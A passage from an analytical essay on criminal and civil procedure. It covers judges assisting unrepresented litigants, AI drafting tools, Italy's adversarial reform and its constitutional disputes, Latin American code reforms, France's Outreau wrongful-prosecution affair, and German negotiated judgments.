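Carpenter and colleagues also watched about 200 hours of hearings on protective orders, which can forbid a person accused of abuse or stalking from contacting the person who asked for the order. They recorded 357 hearings in which at least one person had no lawyer, before 11 judges in three places that they call Centerville, Townville and Plainville. Centerville's ethics rules encouraged judges to help people without lawyers, and its judges received regular training on how to do so. Plainville's rules only permitted help, and its judges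 had no such training. The researchers expected Centerville's judges to help much more.

They found no meaningful difference between the places or between individual judges. Almost everywhere, judges explained little, used legal jargon and often refused to answer questions. In Centerville, a jailed man asked what it meant to "oppose" a postponement, and the judge asked whether he was serious. In Townville, a man objected to photographs of his accuser, saying he had not touched her that day. The judge said that was not the question and admitted the photographs without explaining what a valid objection would be.

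These judges nevertheless asked most of the questions, many of them leading, and often cut people off after a few sentences. They took their questions largely from the petition, a form on which the person seeking the order sets out the allegations. Domestic violence agencies helped many petitioners prepare it. Defendants had no form to fill in and no comparable help. After the petitioner's evidence, a judge would typically ask them something like "Anything you want to tell me?"

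The judges had thus taken process control from the parties but had not looked for evidence on both sides, which a neutral investigator must do. Like the German judges in Schünemann's experiments, they came to the hearing with one side's written account. In this setting, an active judge may increase the advantage of the party who had help beforehand.

In interviews, the judges said they valued fairness and tried to explain things, but were unsure how much help the ethics rules allowed. Carpenter and colleagues think the judges fell back on their training as lawyers in an adversarial system and were under pressure to clear their caseloads. The study covers only 11 judges and one type of case. It also does not show how many decisions would have changed if the judges had asked better questions.

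Judges elsewhere do differ. Carpenter (2018) interviewed judges at an administrative court in Washington, D.C., that encourages active judging. All were willing to adjust procedures, but they differed in whether and how they explained the law or drew out facts. Statz's *It Is Here We Are Loved* describes rural state and tribal judges who step out of the passive role in places with few or no lawyers. The Washington study relied on judges' own accounts, though, and the courtroom observations suggest that these can differ from what judges do.

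### Does discretion create a new inequality?

If each judge decided how much to help, outcomes would depend less on the lawyers but more on the judge. The man with the old debt might learn about his defence from one judge and not from another, and if he wasn't told, he would probably have no remedy. A California guide for judges, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, says that appeal courts will always uphold a judge who adjusts the procedure without prejudicing the other side, and will usually uphold one who refuses. People without lawyers rarely appeal anyway. A judge might also give more help to litigants who are polite or remind her of herself.

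Supporters of active judging can reply that a judge's silence is also a choice and regularly favors the side with a lawyer. Siegel (2024) calls active judging a basic and necessary reform and argues that housing court judges need more power. Others would replace the judge's discretion with a duty. Jessica Steinberg, who co-wrote the 2022 study, takes the Social Security system as her model and would make courts responsible for gathering the facts and raising possible legal claims.

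Imposing a duty on judges to help may not be enough. Centerville's appeal courts require judges to question witnesses in some cases involving people without lawyers, yet its trial judges behaved much like the others. Social Security judges all have the same duty to develop the record, but their award rates still differ widely. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that judges will not give the intended help without formal requirements, regular feedback and lighter caseloads. If so, judicial help would cost more than its supporters often suggest, though perhaps still less than providing a lawyer for everyone.

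A fixed list of questions might be a cheaper way to make help more equal. Bibas proposes that judges or court clerks ask about the basic facts and common defences in simple cases. If every debt defendant had to say when he last made a payment, the age of the debt would come up without the judge deciding whom to help. This would work less well for unusual defences, which would not be on the list.

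### Litigants who draft with AI

People without lawyers increasingly get help from AI. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice*, a February 2026 account of a webinar for American courts, describes litigants using AI to understand procedures and fill in forms. It warns that AI tools can invent citations, overlook local rules, or omit important facts when retelling a person's story. In a poll it cites, about 39% of organizations had guidance on AI for their staff, but only about 7% had any for litigants.

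Better drafting with AI could matter a great deal where judges base their questions on the parties' filings. In a protective order case, a clear written answer from the defendant would give the judge a second account to ask about, if the court accepted one. But the other side can use AI too, so the gap between the parties may not narrow. Bibas thinks AI is probably already better at legal work than people representing themselves, and that courts should allow it but require litigants to check what they file. Neither Bibas nor the webinar account offers evidence on whether people who draft with AI win more often.

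Some courts' rules on AI put people without lawyers at a further disadvantage. Engstrom and Engstrom describe a federal court in North Carolina that banned AI in research for court filings, except for the AI built into standard legal databases such as Westlaw and Lexis, which few people without a lawyer can access. Engstrom and Engstrom want courts to offer their own AI tools, but rules against practicing law without a license also limit how much tailored advice courts and their staff can give.

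AI drafting and a helpful judge do little for a defendant who never responds. The court can then enter a default judgment, and the claimant wins without a contest. In 2024, Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles Superior Court began developing an AI tool that checks these judgments for legal errors before the court enters them. Stanford HAI reports that the tool could catch up to 10% of problematic judgments, which would be a major improvement on manual review, though it would still miss most of them.

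This kind of check largely avoids the dilemma about taking sides, because the court can apply it to every default case and should be checking the claimant's papers anyway. If the man with the old debt never answered the claim, the tool might flag that the company had filed no proof of buying the debt. But it could not detect from the company's papers that he had already paid.

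## Adversarial reforms in Italy and Latin America

Italy and much of Latin America have made their criminal procedure more adversarial, whereas a judge who helps an unrepresented litigant makes an adversarial court slightly more inquisitorial. Under the old criminal codes, a judge ran the investigation and cases were decided largely on a written file. The new codes gave the investigation to prosecutors and the questioning to the parties. Many of the same judges and lawyers worked under both codes, so comparing a country before and after its reform avoids some of the problems of comparing one country with another.

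### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose a country adopts a new code, and three years later the share of prisoners awaiting trial has fallen from 50% to 35%. The code may be the cause, but the government may also have hired more judges. The courts may also have sent more convicted people to prison, which would lower the share even if the number of people awaiting trial stayed the same.

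Staggered adoption helps to separate these causes. If the north adopts the code three years before the south, the south gives some idea of what would have happened without it. If the share falls to 35% in the north and 45% in the south, the code accounts for 10 points of the north's 15-point fall. This assumes that the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the government started where the courts were best prepared. The comparison also becomes harder once the south adopts the code, because the code's effects may still be growing in the north.

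Governments usually introduced a new code together with new courtrooms, more prosecutors and often a public defender office. Even a perfect comparison measures the combined effect of these changes, so a good result does not show that the parties' control of the evidence produced it.

Italy allows only the weaker comparison, because its code took effect across the whole country on 24 October 1989.

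### The Italian code of 1988

Under Italy's 1930 code, an investigating judge led the investigation and compiled a case file, as in France. The trial judge had the whole file and could base the verdict on it alone. Illuminati (2005), in *The Frustrated Turn to Adversarial Procedure in Italy*, writes that trials were often little more than an official reading of the file, with witnesses called mainly to confirm what they had already said. At first the defence had no part in the investigation, but later laws and court rulings gave it a limited role.

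The idea of separating the investigation from the trial goes back to a draft from the early 1960s. According to *The Italian Path to Reform* (Orlandi, 2019), its main author, Francesco Carnelutti, knew little about English or American courts and drew on Italian civil procedure. The draft had little official effect until a scandal weakened the judiciary. In 1983 police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, because two members of the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, had accused him of dealing drugs. A court convicted him in 1985, and an appeal court cleared him a year later. Orlandi thinks the new code would probably never have come into force without the loss of public trust that followed.

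The 1988 code abolished the investigating judge and put the prosecutor in charge of the investigation. Germany had done the same in 1975, while France kept its investigating judge. The code also divided the case file in two. The prosecutor's file holds the results of the investigation. After a preliminary hearing, the judge who sends the case to trial puts together a second, much thinner file for the trial judge. This file contains mainly the defendant's criminal record and evidence that nobody can reproduce in court, such as the record of a search.

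Witness statements stayed out of the second file. If a witness changed her story in court, a lawyer could confront her with what she had told the prosecutor, but the judge could use the earlier statement only to decide whether to believe her, not as proof of what had happened. Police officers could not repeat in court what witnesses had told them. The parties questioned the witnesses, and the judge could call further evidence only when absolutely necessary.

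The thin file protects the trial judge from the bias that Schünemann found in judges who had read the investigation file. But it also leaves the judge poorly prepared to question witnesses, as Damaska warned, so Italy gave the lawyers most of the questioning. If a defence lawyer fails to ask a witness how dark the street was, the judge may have no reason to think of it.

Much of the older system survived. Professional judges still decide most cases and give written reasons. Prosecutors must bring charges whenever the evidence supports them, and must also look for evidence that favors the defendant. Prosecutors and judges still belong to the same profession. Orlandi considers the code closer to German procedure than to American, and describes its attempt to make the prosecution and defense equal as naive.

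### The witnesses who could not remember

Many Italian judges disliked the new code. They were used to searching for the truth themselves, and some thought they could have reached the same results faster under the old code. In the new code's first years, judges referred more challenges against it to the Constitutional Court than courts had referred against the 1930 code in four decades.

One of these challenges came from a murder trial in Bari. Several witnesses, some of them on the day of the crime, had given the prosecutor matching accounts that identified the killers. At the trial they answered every question about the crime with "I don't remember". The trial court complained that it might be convinced the first statements were true and still have to acquit. The government's lawyers defended the rule as a logical part of the system Parliament had chosen.

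In *Sentenza 255/1992* (1992), Italy's constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale, sided with the trial court. It held that the search for truth was the primary aim of a criminal trial and that evidence should not be lost just because it had been collected earlier. It also noted that witness intimidation was common. Trial judges could now treat a witness's earlier statement as proof once a lawyer had used it to challenge her. Two other rulings that year allowed police officers to repeat what witnesses had told them, and allowed the use of statements by an accomplice who refused to answer questions at trial.

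The Court had a serious argument that excluding everything said before the trial rewards defendants who can frighten witnesses, regardless of who is right. But its rulings did not restore the old system, because the investigating judge was gone. The statements now readmitted were ones that police and prosecutors had taken, and Orlandi points out that an investigating judge was more likely to have been impartial. In the prosecutor's office, an accomplice could accuse someone in return for lenient treatment, then stay silent at the trial, and the defence would never get to question him. Results may have depended less on the defence lawyer's skill, but only because the defence had lost its best chance to test the evidence.

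Events outside the courts made the change popular. In 1992 the Mafia murdered two well-known prosecutors in Sicily, and a corruption investigation began that eventually brought down the governing parties. Parliament added further exceptions to the code that August.

Five years later, Parliament passed a law to restore the defendant's right to question accomplices, but the Court struck that down too in 1998. Parliament then amended the constitution, and since 1999 Article 111 has required an impartial judge and the participation of both sides when a criminal court hears evidence. No court may convict someone on the word of a person who has always chosen to avoid the defence's questions. Courts can still use earlier statements if the defendant agrees, if the evidence cannot be repeated, or if someone has demonstrably threatened or bribed the witness. A court facing the Bari witnesses today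 would therefore need proof of intimidation, not just suspicion, to use their earlier statements on that ground.

A 2001 law rewrote the code to match, and the Constitutional Court upheld its main rules in 2002. The dispute had lasted more than a decade, so comparing Italian verdicts from before and after 1989 would mix at least three sets of rules.

### A procedure that needs most cases to avoid it

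Questioning every witness again in court takes time. According to Vigoni's *I procedimenti speciali nel disegno dello ius novum*, the report accompanying the draft code quoted a member of parliament who said the system would work only if a small share of cases reached trial. Illuminati puts the planned share at no more than 20% to 40%.

The code offered defendants several ways to avoid a full trial. In a *patteggiamento*, the defendant and the prosecutor agree on a sentence up to a third below the normal one. In an abbreviated trial, the judge decides from the prosecutor's file, and a convicted defendant's sentence is reduced by a third. For minor offences, a judge can impose a fine by penal decree without hearing the defendant, who may object and ask for a trial. All three rely on the investigation file, so the inquisitorial method remained available for defendants who accepted it.

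Fewer defendants chose the shorter procedures than the drafters had hoped. In the early 2000s, about 15% of decisions came from a *patteggiamento* and 10% from an abbreviated trial. In the court year 2021/22, these two procedures accounted for only 8% of the cases that ended before the preliminary judge. Among cases that reached the trial courts, 188,372 went through an ordinary trial and 74,394 through a shorter one.

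A simple calculation helps to explain this. A defendant who would get 36 months after a full trial can settle for 24. But 55% of ordinary trials in 2021/22 ended in acquittal. If his chance of conviction is 45%, the average sentence he can expect from a trial is about 16 months, so he should settle only if he thinks conviction is more than two-thirds likely. The abbreviated trial has the same discount and still allows an acquittal. It is worth choosing unless the file makes a conviction more than one and a half times as likely as a full trial would. (Defendants facing strong evidence are more likely to settle, so 45% probably understates their risk at trial.)

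Delay made a trial even more attractive. Illuminati gives average times of 381 days in the prosecutor's office, 324 until the preliminary hearing, 341 for the trial and up to 543 for an appeal. These total more than four years, and the limitation period could run out before a final judgment. Defence lawyers therefore had good reason to delay as much as possible. This form of unequal advocacy is unrelated to fact-finding and benefits clients who can pay for a long case.

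Slow trials also damage the evidence. The system relies on what witnesses say in court, and after three years they may remember little. The statements they gave at the time are mostly in the file that the trial judge is not allowed to read.

### Italy since 2022

A reform in late 2022, named after the justice minister Marta Cartabia, added incentives to choose the shorter procedures. One change made it easier to get an abbreviated trial with extra evidence, because judges now compare the work involved with that of a full trial, according to Giustizia Insieme's *Scheda n. 13* (2022). Prosecutors and preliminary judges must now drop a case unless they can reasonably predict a conviction. Vigoni warns that this test gives the investigation more weight and makes the trial less central. The test should spare some defendants a pointless trial, but those who are tried will go to trial after a judge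 has predicted their conviction.

Criminal cases have become faster. Istat's *Efficienza del sistema giustizia* (2026) reports the following times, in days.

| Year | Trial courts | Appeal courts | Court of Cassation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 392 | 835 | 166 | 1,392 |
| 2020 | 518 | 1,191 | 238 | 1,947 |
| 2022 | 366 | 755 | 132 | 1,253 |
| 2023 | 286 | 649 | 110 | 1,045 |
| 2025 | 312 | 524 | 122 | 958 |

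These figures measure how long the courts would need to clear their pending cases at their current pace, not how long actual cases last. By this measure, Italy beat the 25% reduction it had promised the European Union in return for recovery funds. The share of appeals that expired under the statute of limitations also fell, from 25.8% to 19.4%.

The size of the improvement in the table depends heavily on the starting year. The total fell 31% from 2019, 51% from the pandemic year of 2020, and only 8% from 2023. Much of the recovery came before the Cartabia reform could have had much effect, and the trial courts have slowed again since 2023. Fabri (2026), in *Pnrr, dati più vicini ai target. Ma non è un cambio strutturale*, sees no structural improvement behind the numbers.

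The latest dispute concerned judges' links to prosecutors, who take the same entrance exam and answer to the same governing council. A defence lawyer may reasonably wonder whether judges favour prosecutors as colleagues, even when the trial file is thin. Giorgia Meloni's government proposed a constitutional amendment to separate their careers and councils. Voters rejected it in March 2026 by 53.75% to 46.25%, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* (2026).

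Although voters rejected the amendment, ordinary laws already make it very difficult to move between the jobs of judge and prosecutor, as Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026) explains. Much of the criticism concerned other parts of the amendment, such as choosing council members by lot. In September, Justice Minister Carlo Nordio said a new reform would take time, according to Italpress' *Giustizia, Nordio "Sconfitta referendum dolorosa, ora ci vorrà tempo per riforma"* (2026).

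### How the model spread through Latin America

*Revolution in Latin American Criminal Procedure* (Langer, 2007) reports that fourteen Latin American countries adopted new codes of criminal procedure in about fifteen years. The codes differed, but most introduced public trials with live testimony and put prosecutors instead of judges in charge of investigations. They also gave defendants more rights before trial and allowed plea bargaining.

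Langer interviewed 62 people involved in the reforms and concluded that a network of Latin American lawyers had drafted and promoted the codes, rather than the United States exporting its own system. The lawyers persuaded the US Agency for International Development and other lenders and donors that new codes would strengthen democracy and economic growth. They persuaded politicians at home, on the left and the right, that the codes would make the courts fairer, faster and more open. As more countries adopted new codes, the lawyers could point to a regional trend, which put pressure on the rest.

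This history complicates the evaluations. The reformers promised several things, so a code could succeed at one and fail at another. Countries also changed their codes when people were already worried about the courts, so it is risky to compare them with countries that kept their old codes.

### Detention, torture and crime

Chile introduced its code region by region between 2000 and 2005, leaving the capital until last. About half of its prisoners were awaiting trial or judgment when the reform began, and about a quarter were by the end of the decade. The new code required prosecutors to request and justify detention at a hearing with a defence lawyer present, so it is a plausible cause of the fall. But Chile was also imprisoning many more convicted people, which lowered the share awaiting trial or judgment. That share has since climbed back above a third, after the legislature made detention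 easier to order, so the code evidently did not determine the level of detention by itself.

Under Mexico's old procedure, a confession in the prosecutor's file could decide a case, which gave police a reason to extract one by force. A constitutional reform in 2008 required verdicts to be based, with few exceptions, only on evidence presented at the trial. The states introduced the new system at different times, up to a deadline in June 2016.

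Beatriz Magaloni and Luis Rodriguez used these differences in *Institutionalized Police Brutality* (2020). They analyzed a 2016 government survey of more than 58,000 prisoners about their treatment by the authorities after arrest. Nearly two-thirds reported physical violence. Magaloni and Rodriguez compared prisoners by when and where police had arrested them, and found that the new procedure reduced torture, while the use of the military in policing increased it.

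This is some of the best evidence for any of the reforms, because it rests on more than a national trend. However, the survey left out people the courts had already released, including any freed because a judge excluded a forced confession. The result also covers only what police did to suspects, and does not show whether the courts convicted the right people.

Critics of the reforms argue that they increased crime. About 70% of Latin American countries switched to an adversarial model, and crime in the region then rose sharply, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the U.S. Adversarial Model in Latin American Crime* (Zorro Medina, Acosta and Mejía, 2020). Drug trafficking and much else changed in the same period, so that comparison alone proves little. Colombia offers a better test because it introduced its code in four stages between 2005 and 2008, one group of judicial districts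 at a time. Zorro Medina and colleagues found that the change increased crime there, probably because police made fewer arrests.

If so, the reform did real harm, but it is hard to say how much of that harm reflects a flaw in the new system. Colombian police now had to justify an arrest before a judge within 36 hours. Some of the arrests they no longer made would have been of guilty people, and others would have been unlawful. Police and prosecutors were also still learning the system, so a study of the first years may overstate the lasting effect.

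### Did the defence lawyer come to matter more?

None of these studies measured persuadability, so any answer has to rely on less direct evidence. Measuring it would require comparing the results of stronger and weaker defence lawyers under both the old code and the new one, ideally with courts assigning the lawyers at random.

The Italian code gave the defence more to do. Since 2000, defence lawyers have been able to carry out their own investigations, and the results carry the same legal weight as the prosecutor's. Illuminati found that few lawyers used this power and that the prosecutor's inquiry was usually the only one. Investigations cost money, and the prosecutor has the police to carry them out. Italy pays private lawyers to represent poor defendants but did not create a public defender office with its own investigators.

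The penal decrees suggest that a lot may depend on putting up a defence. Italian judges issued 41,323 of them in 2021/22, and defendants objected to about 44%. Of the objections that led to a trial, 67.5% ended in acquittal. People with good defences are more likely to object, so those who didn't object would have been acquitted less often. Still, some of the 23,107 decrees that became final probably went to people who would have won if a lawyer had told them to object.

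Chile did far more to equalize the parties. Before the reform, law graduates completing their compulsory unpaid training handled many poor defendants' cases. In 2001 Chile created a national public defender office, which employs its own lawyers and hires private ones under contract. Poor defendants therefore gained professional lawyers at about the same time as the procedure began to depend on them. This was sensible, but it means nobody can tell from Chile's results what the new procedure would have done without the new lawyers.

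Mexico's 2008 reform required the states to pay public defenders at least as much as prosecutors. Equal pay should help attract good lawyers, but it does not limit their caseloads or pay for investigators. A defender who earns as much as the prosecutor is still at a disadvantage without an investigator to find witnesses. Philadelphia's successful public defenders also had investigators.

Mexico has weakened the reform in other ways. Its constitution makes pretrial detention automatic for a list of offences, which Congress extended again at the end of 2024. For those offences, a better lawyer cannot win a client's release by showing that the client is unlikely to flee. In 2025 Mexico began electing its judges by popular vote, which may affect how willing they are to rule for an unpopular defendant.

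Defenders of the reforms have good evidence that they reduced torture and some evidence that they reduced detention. They can also argue, as Illuminati does, that how a court reaches a verdict matters as much as the verdict. The critics are right that the new procedure is expensive and that Italy never provided the money for it. The reforms also made defendants more dependent on a capable lawyer. Public defender offices were a reasonable response, but no one has measured whether they were enough.

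## The Outreau affair and the power of the investigating judge

Critics of France's decision to keep the investigating judge usually point to the Outreau affair, in which a real case of child abuse in northern France grew into the prosecution of a paedophile ring that did not exist. The fullest official account is the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006), based on an inquiry that heard 221 people and had access to the whole court file.

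### From one family to seventeen defendants

Thierry Delay and Myriam Badaoui lived on a housing estate in Outreau, near Boulogne-sur-Mer. In February 2000, at Badaoui's request, a judge placed three of their sons with foster families. The eldest boy was already in foster care. Late that year the boys told their foster carers that their parents had abused them, and soon named other adults too. Police arrested the parents in February 2001, and the case went to Fabrice Burgaud, an investigating judge in his first post.

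Delay denied everything. Badaoui admitted the abuse and over the following months accused more and more people. Two neighbours, Aurélie Grenon and her partner David Delplanque, also confessed and supported many of her accusations. The people they accused included a taxi driver, a bailiff, a priest and a woman who sold bread from a van. One of the accused, François Mourmand, died in prison on 9 June 2002 while awaiting trial.

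The trial opened in Saint-Omer in May 2004, before professional judges and a jury. Badaoui told the court that the others were innocent, then accused them again a few days later. The court gave its verdict on 2 July. The six people who appealed had a second trial in Paris, which ended on 1 December 2005.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Convicted in 2004, did not appeal | 4 |
| Acquitted in 2004 | 7 |
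| Convicted in 2004, acquitted on appeal in 2005 | 6 |
| Died in detention before trial | 1 |

The four who did not appeal were Delay (sentenced to 20 years), Badaoui (15), Delplanque (6) and Grenon (4). The courts recognized twelve children as victims, so the original suspicion was correct. But twelve of the thirteen people acquitted had spent nearly 26 years in detention in total, an average of more than two years each.

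### A theory in search of evidence

In June 2001 the local prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, told his superiors it was an established fact that the adults were making pornographic recordings of the children to sell. The file contained no proof of this, but Burgaud believed it too. In Badaoui's statements, the ringleader was Daniel Legrand senior, who supposedly ran sex shops and owned or rented a farm in Belgium. Legrand was a metalworker who earned 8,000 francs a month and was sleeping in his car when police arrested him.

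Badaoui did not know Legrand. In the record of her interview on 27 August 2001, she talks for 33 lines with no question shown and states that the owner "is indeed called" Daniel Legrand. That sounds like the answer to a question, and the inquiry's rapporteur suspected that Burgaud had mentioned the name first. Burgaud denied it, and his clerk could not remember. Burgaud dictated the record himself, as German judges do.

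According to the record, Burgaud also asked Delplanque in October 2001 about Legrand and the bailiff, Alain Marécaux. Delplanque said he knew neither. Burgaud asked whether he was afraid of them, whether they had threatened him, and whether he was certain that Marécaux was innocent. Delplanque then accused Marécaux, and soon Legrand as well. Badaoui had already complained in a letter that the more she told the truth, the more the judge wanted her to lie.

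Burgaud also held 17 confrontations, meetings in his office at which an accused person faced an accuser. In 14 of them, the accused faced several accusers at once. Badaoui repeated her accusation, the accused denied it, and Grenon and Delplanque usually agreed with Badaoui. Burgaud would then ask the accused how three people held in different prisons could give matching accounts, although the three had just heard each other's answers. Thierry Dausque had to respond to this without a lawyer.

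Burgaud told the inquiry that he had hesitated, but thought a group meeting would let people challenge one another. Separate meetings would also have taken time, since he would have needed about fifty. But without them he could not tell whether people actually agreed or were repeating what others had said.

In January 2002 Burgaud accidentally tested his main witness, Badaoui, when he read her a letter from Legrand's son, who was also under investigation. The letter said that Delay had murdered a Belgian girl. Badaoui confirmed the story and described the girl's clothes, but the story was invented. Burgaud continued to rely on her, and in June 2002 he was still asking her about Legrand's alleged trade in recordings. Police never found the recordings, the profits or any link between Legrand and a Belgian farm. In July 2002 the police commissioner in charge concluded that the truth was probably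 "much simpler and much more sordid".

### Children, experts and refused requests

The boys' accounts contradicted each other from the start. When police asked them about Roselyne Godard, the bread seller, one boy said she had done nothing. Another got her surname and husband wrong and said she had six children, when she had one. Burgaud asked her how four children interviewed in separate rooms could make similar statements about her, then charged her. Interviewing them separately proved little, because the brothers could have talked beforehand.

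The first photographs that police showed the boys were all of suspects. A police captain with twenty years' experience admitted that normal practice was to include people who were not suspects, but said the judge had told him which pictures to use.

Several defendants asked to confront the children. Burgaud refused, citing a psychologist's opinion that this would increase the children's trauma. The psychiatrist Paul Bensussan told the inquiry that the answer depended on how the judge worded the question. A neutral judge would ask whether a child was fit for a confrontation, while a judge who wanted to avoid one would ask whether it might revive the child's anxiety, and the answer to that is always yes. The children still had to face the defendants at a public trial.

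Expert opinion carried less weight when it helped the defence. A girl accused Pierre Martel, the taxi driver, but a psychologist warned that her account lacked authenticity and a doctor's findings contradicted an earlier one. The courts still sent him for trial on her accusation.

French law required Burgaud to look for evidence of innocence, but defence lawyers had to do much of this work. The only precise date in the accusations against Martel was Mother's Day 2000. His lawyer asked the judge to check whether Martel had been at a golf competition all that day, and police confirmed that he had. The lawyer for Marécaux's wife, Odile, asked for the file of an earlier complaint, in which the boys had blamed a stranger for their father's abuse because their mother told them to. The file arrived without a report from January 1999, in which a doctor had found no clinical sign of abuse shortly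 after Odile had supposedly attacked one of the boys. The lawyer had to ask twice more and then appeal to get the report, and Odile still went to trial.

Although a neutral official led the Outreau investigation, a defendant still needed a lawyer who knew what to ask for and kept asking. But a good lawyer could achieve less than in an adversarial system, because the judge could refuse requests and the lawyer had little power to investigate alone.

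### Why other judges did not correct the mistake

Burgaud could detain defendants only with the approval of a separate judge, the judge of liberties and detention, and defendants could appeal to a panel called the investigating chamber. The Assemblée nationale's inquiry described the judge of liberties and detention as a judge alone with a paper file, and called the investigating chamber a "chamber of confirmation". The chamber heard appeals in private, and defence lawyers could make only brief remarks to it.

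If six judges review a case independently and each has an even chance of noticing a serious flaw, all six will miss it less than 2% of the time. But if they all read a file in which the flaw is hard to see, six reviews may be little better than one. The Outreau file recorded that three adults agreed, but a reviewer had to read it closely to see how they had come to agree.

Some reviewers saw the problem but did not correct it. The investigating chamber refused Alain Marécaux a separate confrontation because his lawyer had been able to ask questions at the group confrontation. Burgaud's successor, Cyril Lacombe, rejected a batch of defence requests the day after he formally took over. He told one defendant that nothing justified "new" separate confrontations, although she had never had one.

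The prosecutor could have asked for further inquiries or appealed against Burgaud's decisions, but during the investigation he did neither. The one disagreement was over Karine Duchochois, whose detention a deputy prosecutor opposed. The detention judge refused to detain her, and she was the only one of the thirteen to stay free. Perhaps that judge would question the file only when officials disagreed.

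### The inquiry and the reforms

The inquiry blamed Burgaud in part, but it also criticized slow social services, careless interviews with children, excessive faith in experts, obstacles to the defence, weak review and media pressure. Its members unanimously adopted 80 proposals, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan de session 2005/2006*. Justice ministry inspectors were more lenient toward the judge. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 100299*, the deputy Éric Raoult complained that they had found no fault by Burgaud and seemed to be protecting a colleague. The judges' disciplinary council reprimanded Burgaud in 2009.

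Parliament began debating a bill on the balance of criminal procedure in December 2006, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2006) records. The resulting law of 5 March 2007 addressed several of the failures. It gave an accused person the right to request a separate confrontation with each accuser, which a judge can no longer refuse just because a group confrontation is planned. It also introduced video recording of judges' interviews with suspects in serious cases, which would have shown who first mentioned Legrand's name. Organized crime and terrorism cases were initially exempt from recording.

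The most ambitious part of the law would have replaced the lone investigating judge with a panel of three from 2010. Governments postponed the change several times, mainly because there were too few judges, and Parliament repealed it in 2016. Larger courts now have groups of investigating judges, and two or more can share a serious or complex case.

In January 2009 President Nicolas Sarkozy proposed abolishing the office. A committee under Philippe Léger, a senior judge, recommended that prosecutors lead every investigation while a judge protected the suspect's rights. Opponents objected that prosecutors answer to the justice minister, who might interfere in cases involving politicians. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Moulin v France* that French prosecutors were not independent enough to review an arrest as a judge would. The government shelved the plan, and France still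 has investigating judges. Abolition might not have helped at Outreau, where the prosecutor had put the false theory in writing within months.

### What one case can show

The accusations began to collapse when the accusers had to repeat them in open court, where defence lawyers could challenge them. This is good evidence for testing witnesses live instead of relying on the case file. But the court still convicted six innocent people at the first trial, after Badaoui had changed her story twice in front of it.

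They were saved by a complete second trial on appeal, which France had allowed in its most serious cases only since 2001. A few years earlier, they would probably have stayed in prison. English defendants have no equivalent right after a jury trial. Brants and Field (2016), in *Truth-finding, procedural traditions and cultural trust*, explain that the Court of Appeal usually expects fresh evidence before overturning a conviction.

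Adversarial courts have also tried imaginary abuse rings. In Kern County, California, courts convicted at least 36 people in the 1980s after suggestive interviews with children, and later overturned 34 of the convictions. In the McMartin preschool case in Los Angeles, one defendant spent five years in jail before prosecutors dropped the case without a conviction. Lawyers cross-examined witnesses in these cases too. The shared cause seems to be how adults questioned the children long before trial.

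Brants and Field cite international surveys by Ronald Huff and Martin Killias, which found that wrongful convictions have similar direct causes in the inquisitorial and adversarial traditions, including mistaken eyewitnesses, poor expert evidence and failures by police, lawyers and judges. Brants and Field argue that each tradition is most vulnerable where people trust it most.

English procedure relies on the defence to investigate. Researchers who spent 198 weeks observing defence lawyers, mostly in the late 1980s, saw them interview only eighteen potential witnesses. The police may not interview such witnesses either. Ivan Fergus named four alibi witnesses in his first police interview, but the police traced none of them in the six months before his trial, despite seven requests from the prosecution.

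Dutch criminal procedure relies on trust in the official file. After the murder of a child in a Schiedam park, a man confessed under long questioning and soon retracted his confession. His DNA was not at the scene, and he did not match the description given by a second child, who survived. Forensic scientists twice told prosecutors that they doubted his guilt, but left this out of their report. The prosecutors did not tell the court or the defence about these doubts. Two courts convicted him before another man, whose DNA matched, confessed. Prosecutors rather than an investigating judge had led the inquiry, so the danger comes more from relying on a single official account than from the judge's office.

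Nobody can settle the argument by counting wrongful convictions, because courts record only the ones they discover. If one country wrongly convicts 100 people a year and discovers two of the errors, while another wrongly convicts 50 and discovers five, the second will look worse although it makes half as many mistakes.

The chance of discovering a wrongful conviction depends on the rules for reopening a case, and Nan, Holvast and Lestrade describe different approaches in nine European countries. The Dutch rules are demanding. *Between Legal Certainty and Doubt* (Holvast, Nan and Lestrade, 2021) points to a strict test for new evidence, an advisory committee that filters out too many requests, and the cost of the lawyer every applicant must have. Even known cases can be hard to find, and *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium* (2026) used the official gazette and newspaper archives to find them.

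A French count of wrongful convictions would leave out Outreau if it included only final convictions that courts later overturned. Seven of the thirteen were never convicted, and the other six won an ordinary appeal before their convictions became final.

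## Negotiated judgments in German criminal courts

German criminal judges are tempted to investigate too little, the opposite of the error at Outreau, where a judge kept pursuing a theory he should have dropped. The Code of Criminal Procedure requires German judges to establish the truth on their own initiative, even when the defendant confesses. But judges and defence lawyers had already begun trading confessions for lower sentences by 1979, when Langbein published an article on Germany called "Land Without Plea Bargaining". In a negotiated judgment, the defendant confesses, and the court limits the sentence and usually hears little other evidence.

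### From private talks to a statute

In 1982 a defence lawyer described negotiated judgments in a law journal under the pseudonym Detlef Deal. The talks often took place outside the courtroom, and defendants often agreed not to appeal, so higher courts saw few of the cases. The Federal Constitutional Court (2013) traces the practice to at least the 1970s and gives workload as one of the main reasons for it. Cases had become more complex and parliament kept adding offences, but the German states had not hired enough staff.

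Weigend and Turner's *The Constitutionality of Negotiated Criminal Judgments in Germany* describes negotiated judgments as a practice that grew from the grassroots and that the Federal Court of Justice, the highest ordinary criminal court, later accepted. In 1997 the court allowed deals if the judge disclosed them at the public trial, promised only an upper limit on the sentence and checked the confession. It did not allow bargaining over the verdict. In 2005 it barred judges from including a promise not to appeal in a deal, and asked parliament to regulate the practice.

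In 2009 the German parliament authorized negotiated judgments in section 257c of the Code of Criminal Procedure. *Negotiated Agreements and Open Communication in Criminal Trials*, by König and Harrendorf, translates the section as allowing a court to reach an agreement with the participants "on the further course and outcome of the proceedings". The section's next sentence leaves the duty to investigate unchanged, so a judge who negotiates an agreement must still find out what happened.

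### What a court may promise

The court can agree on upper and lower limits for the sentence and on how the parties will conduct the trial. For example, the defence may agree not to ask for more witnesses. Every deal should include a confession, and both the defendant and the prosecutor must consent. The court may not bargain over which offence the defendant committed or promise an exact sentence.

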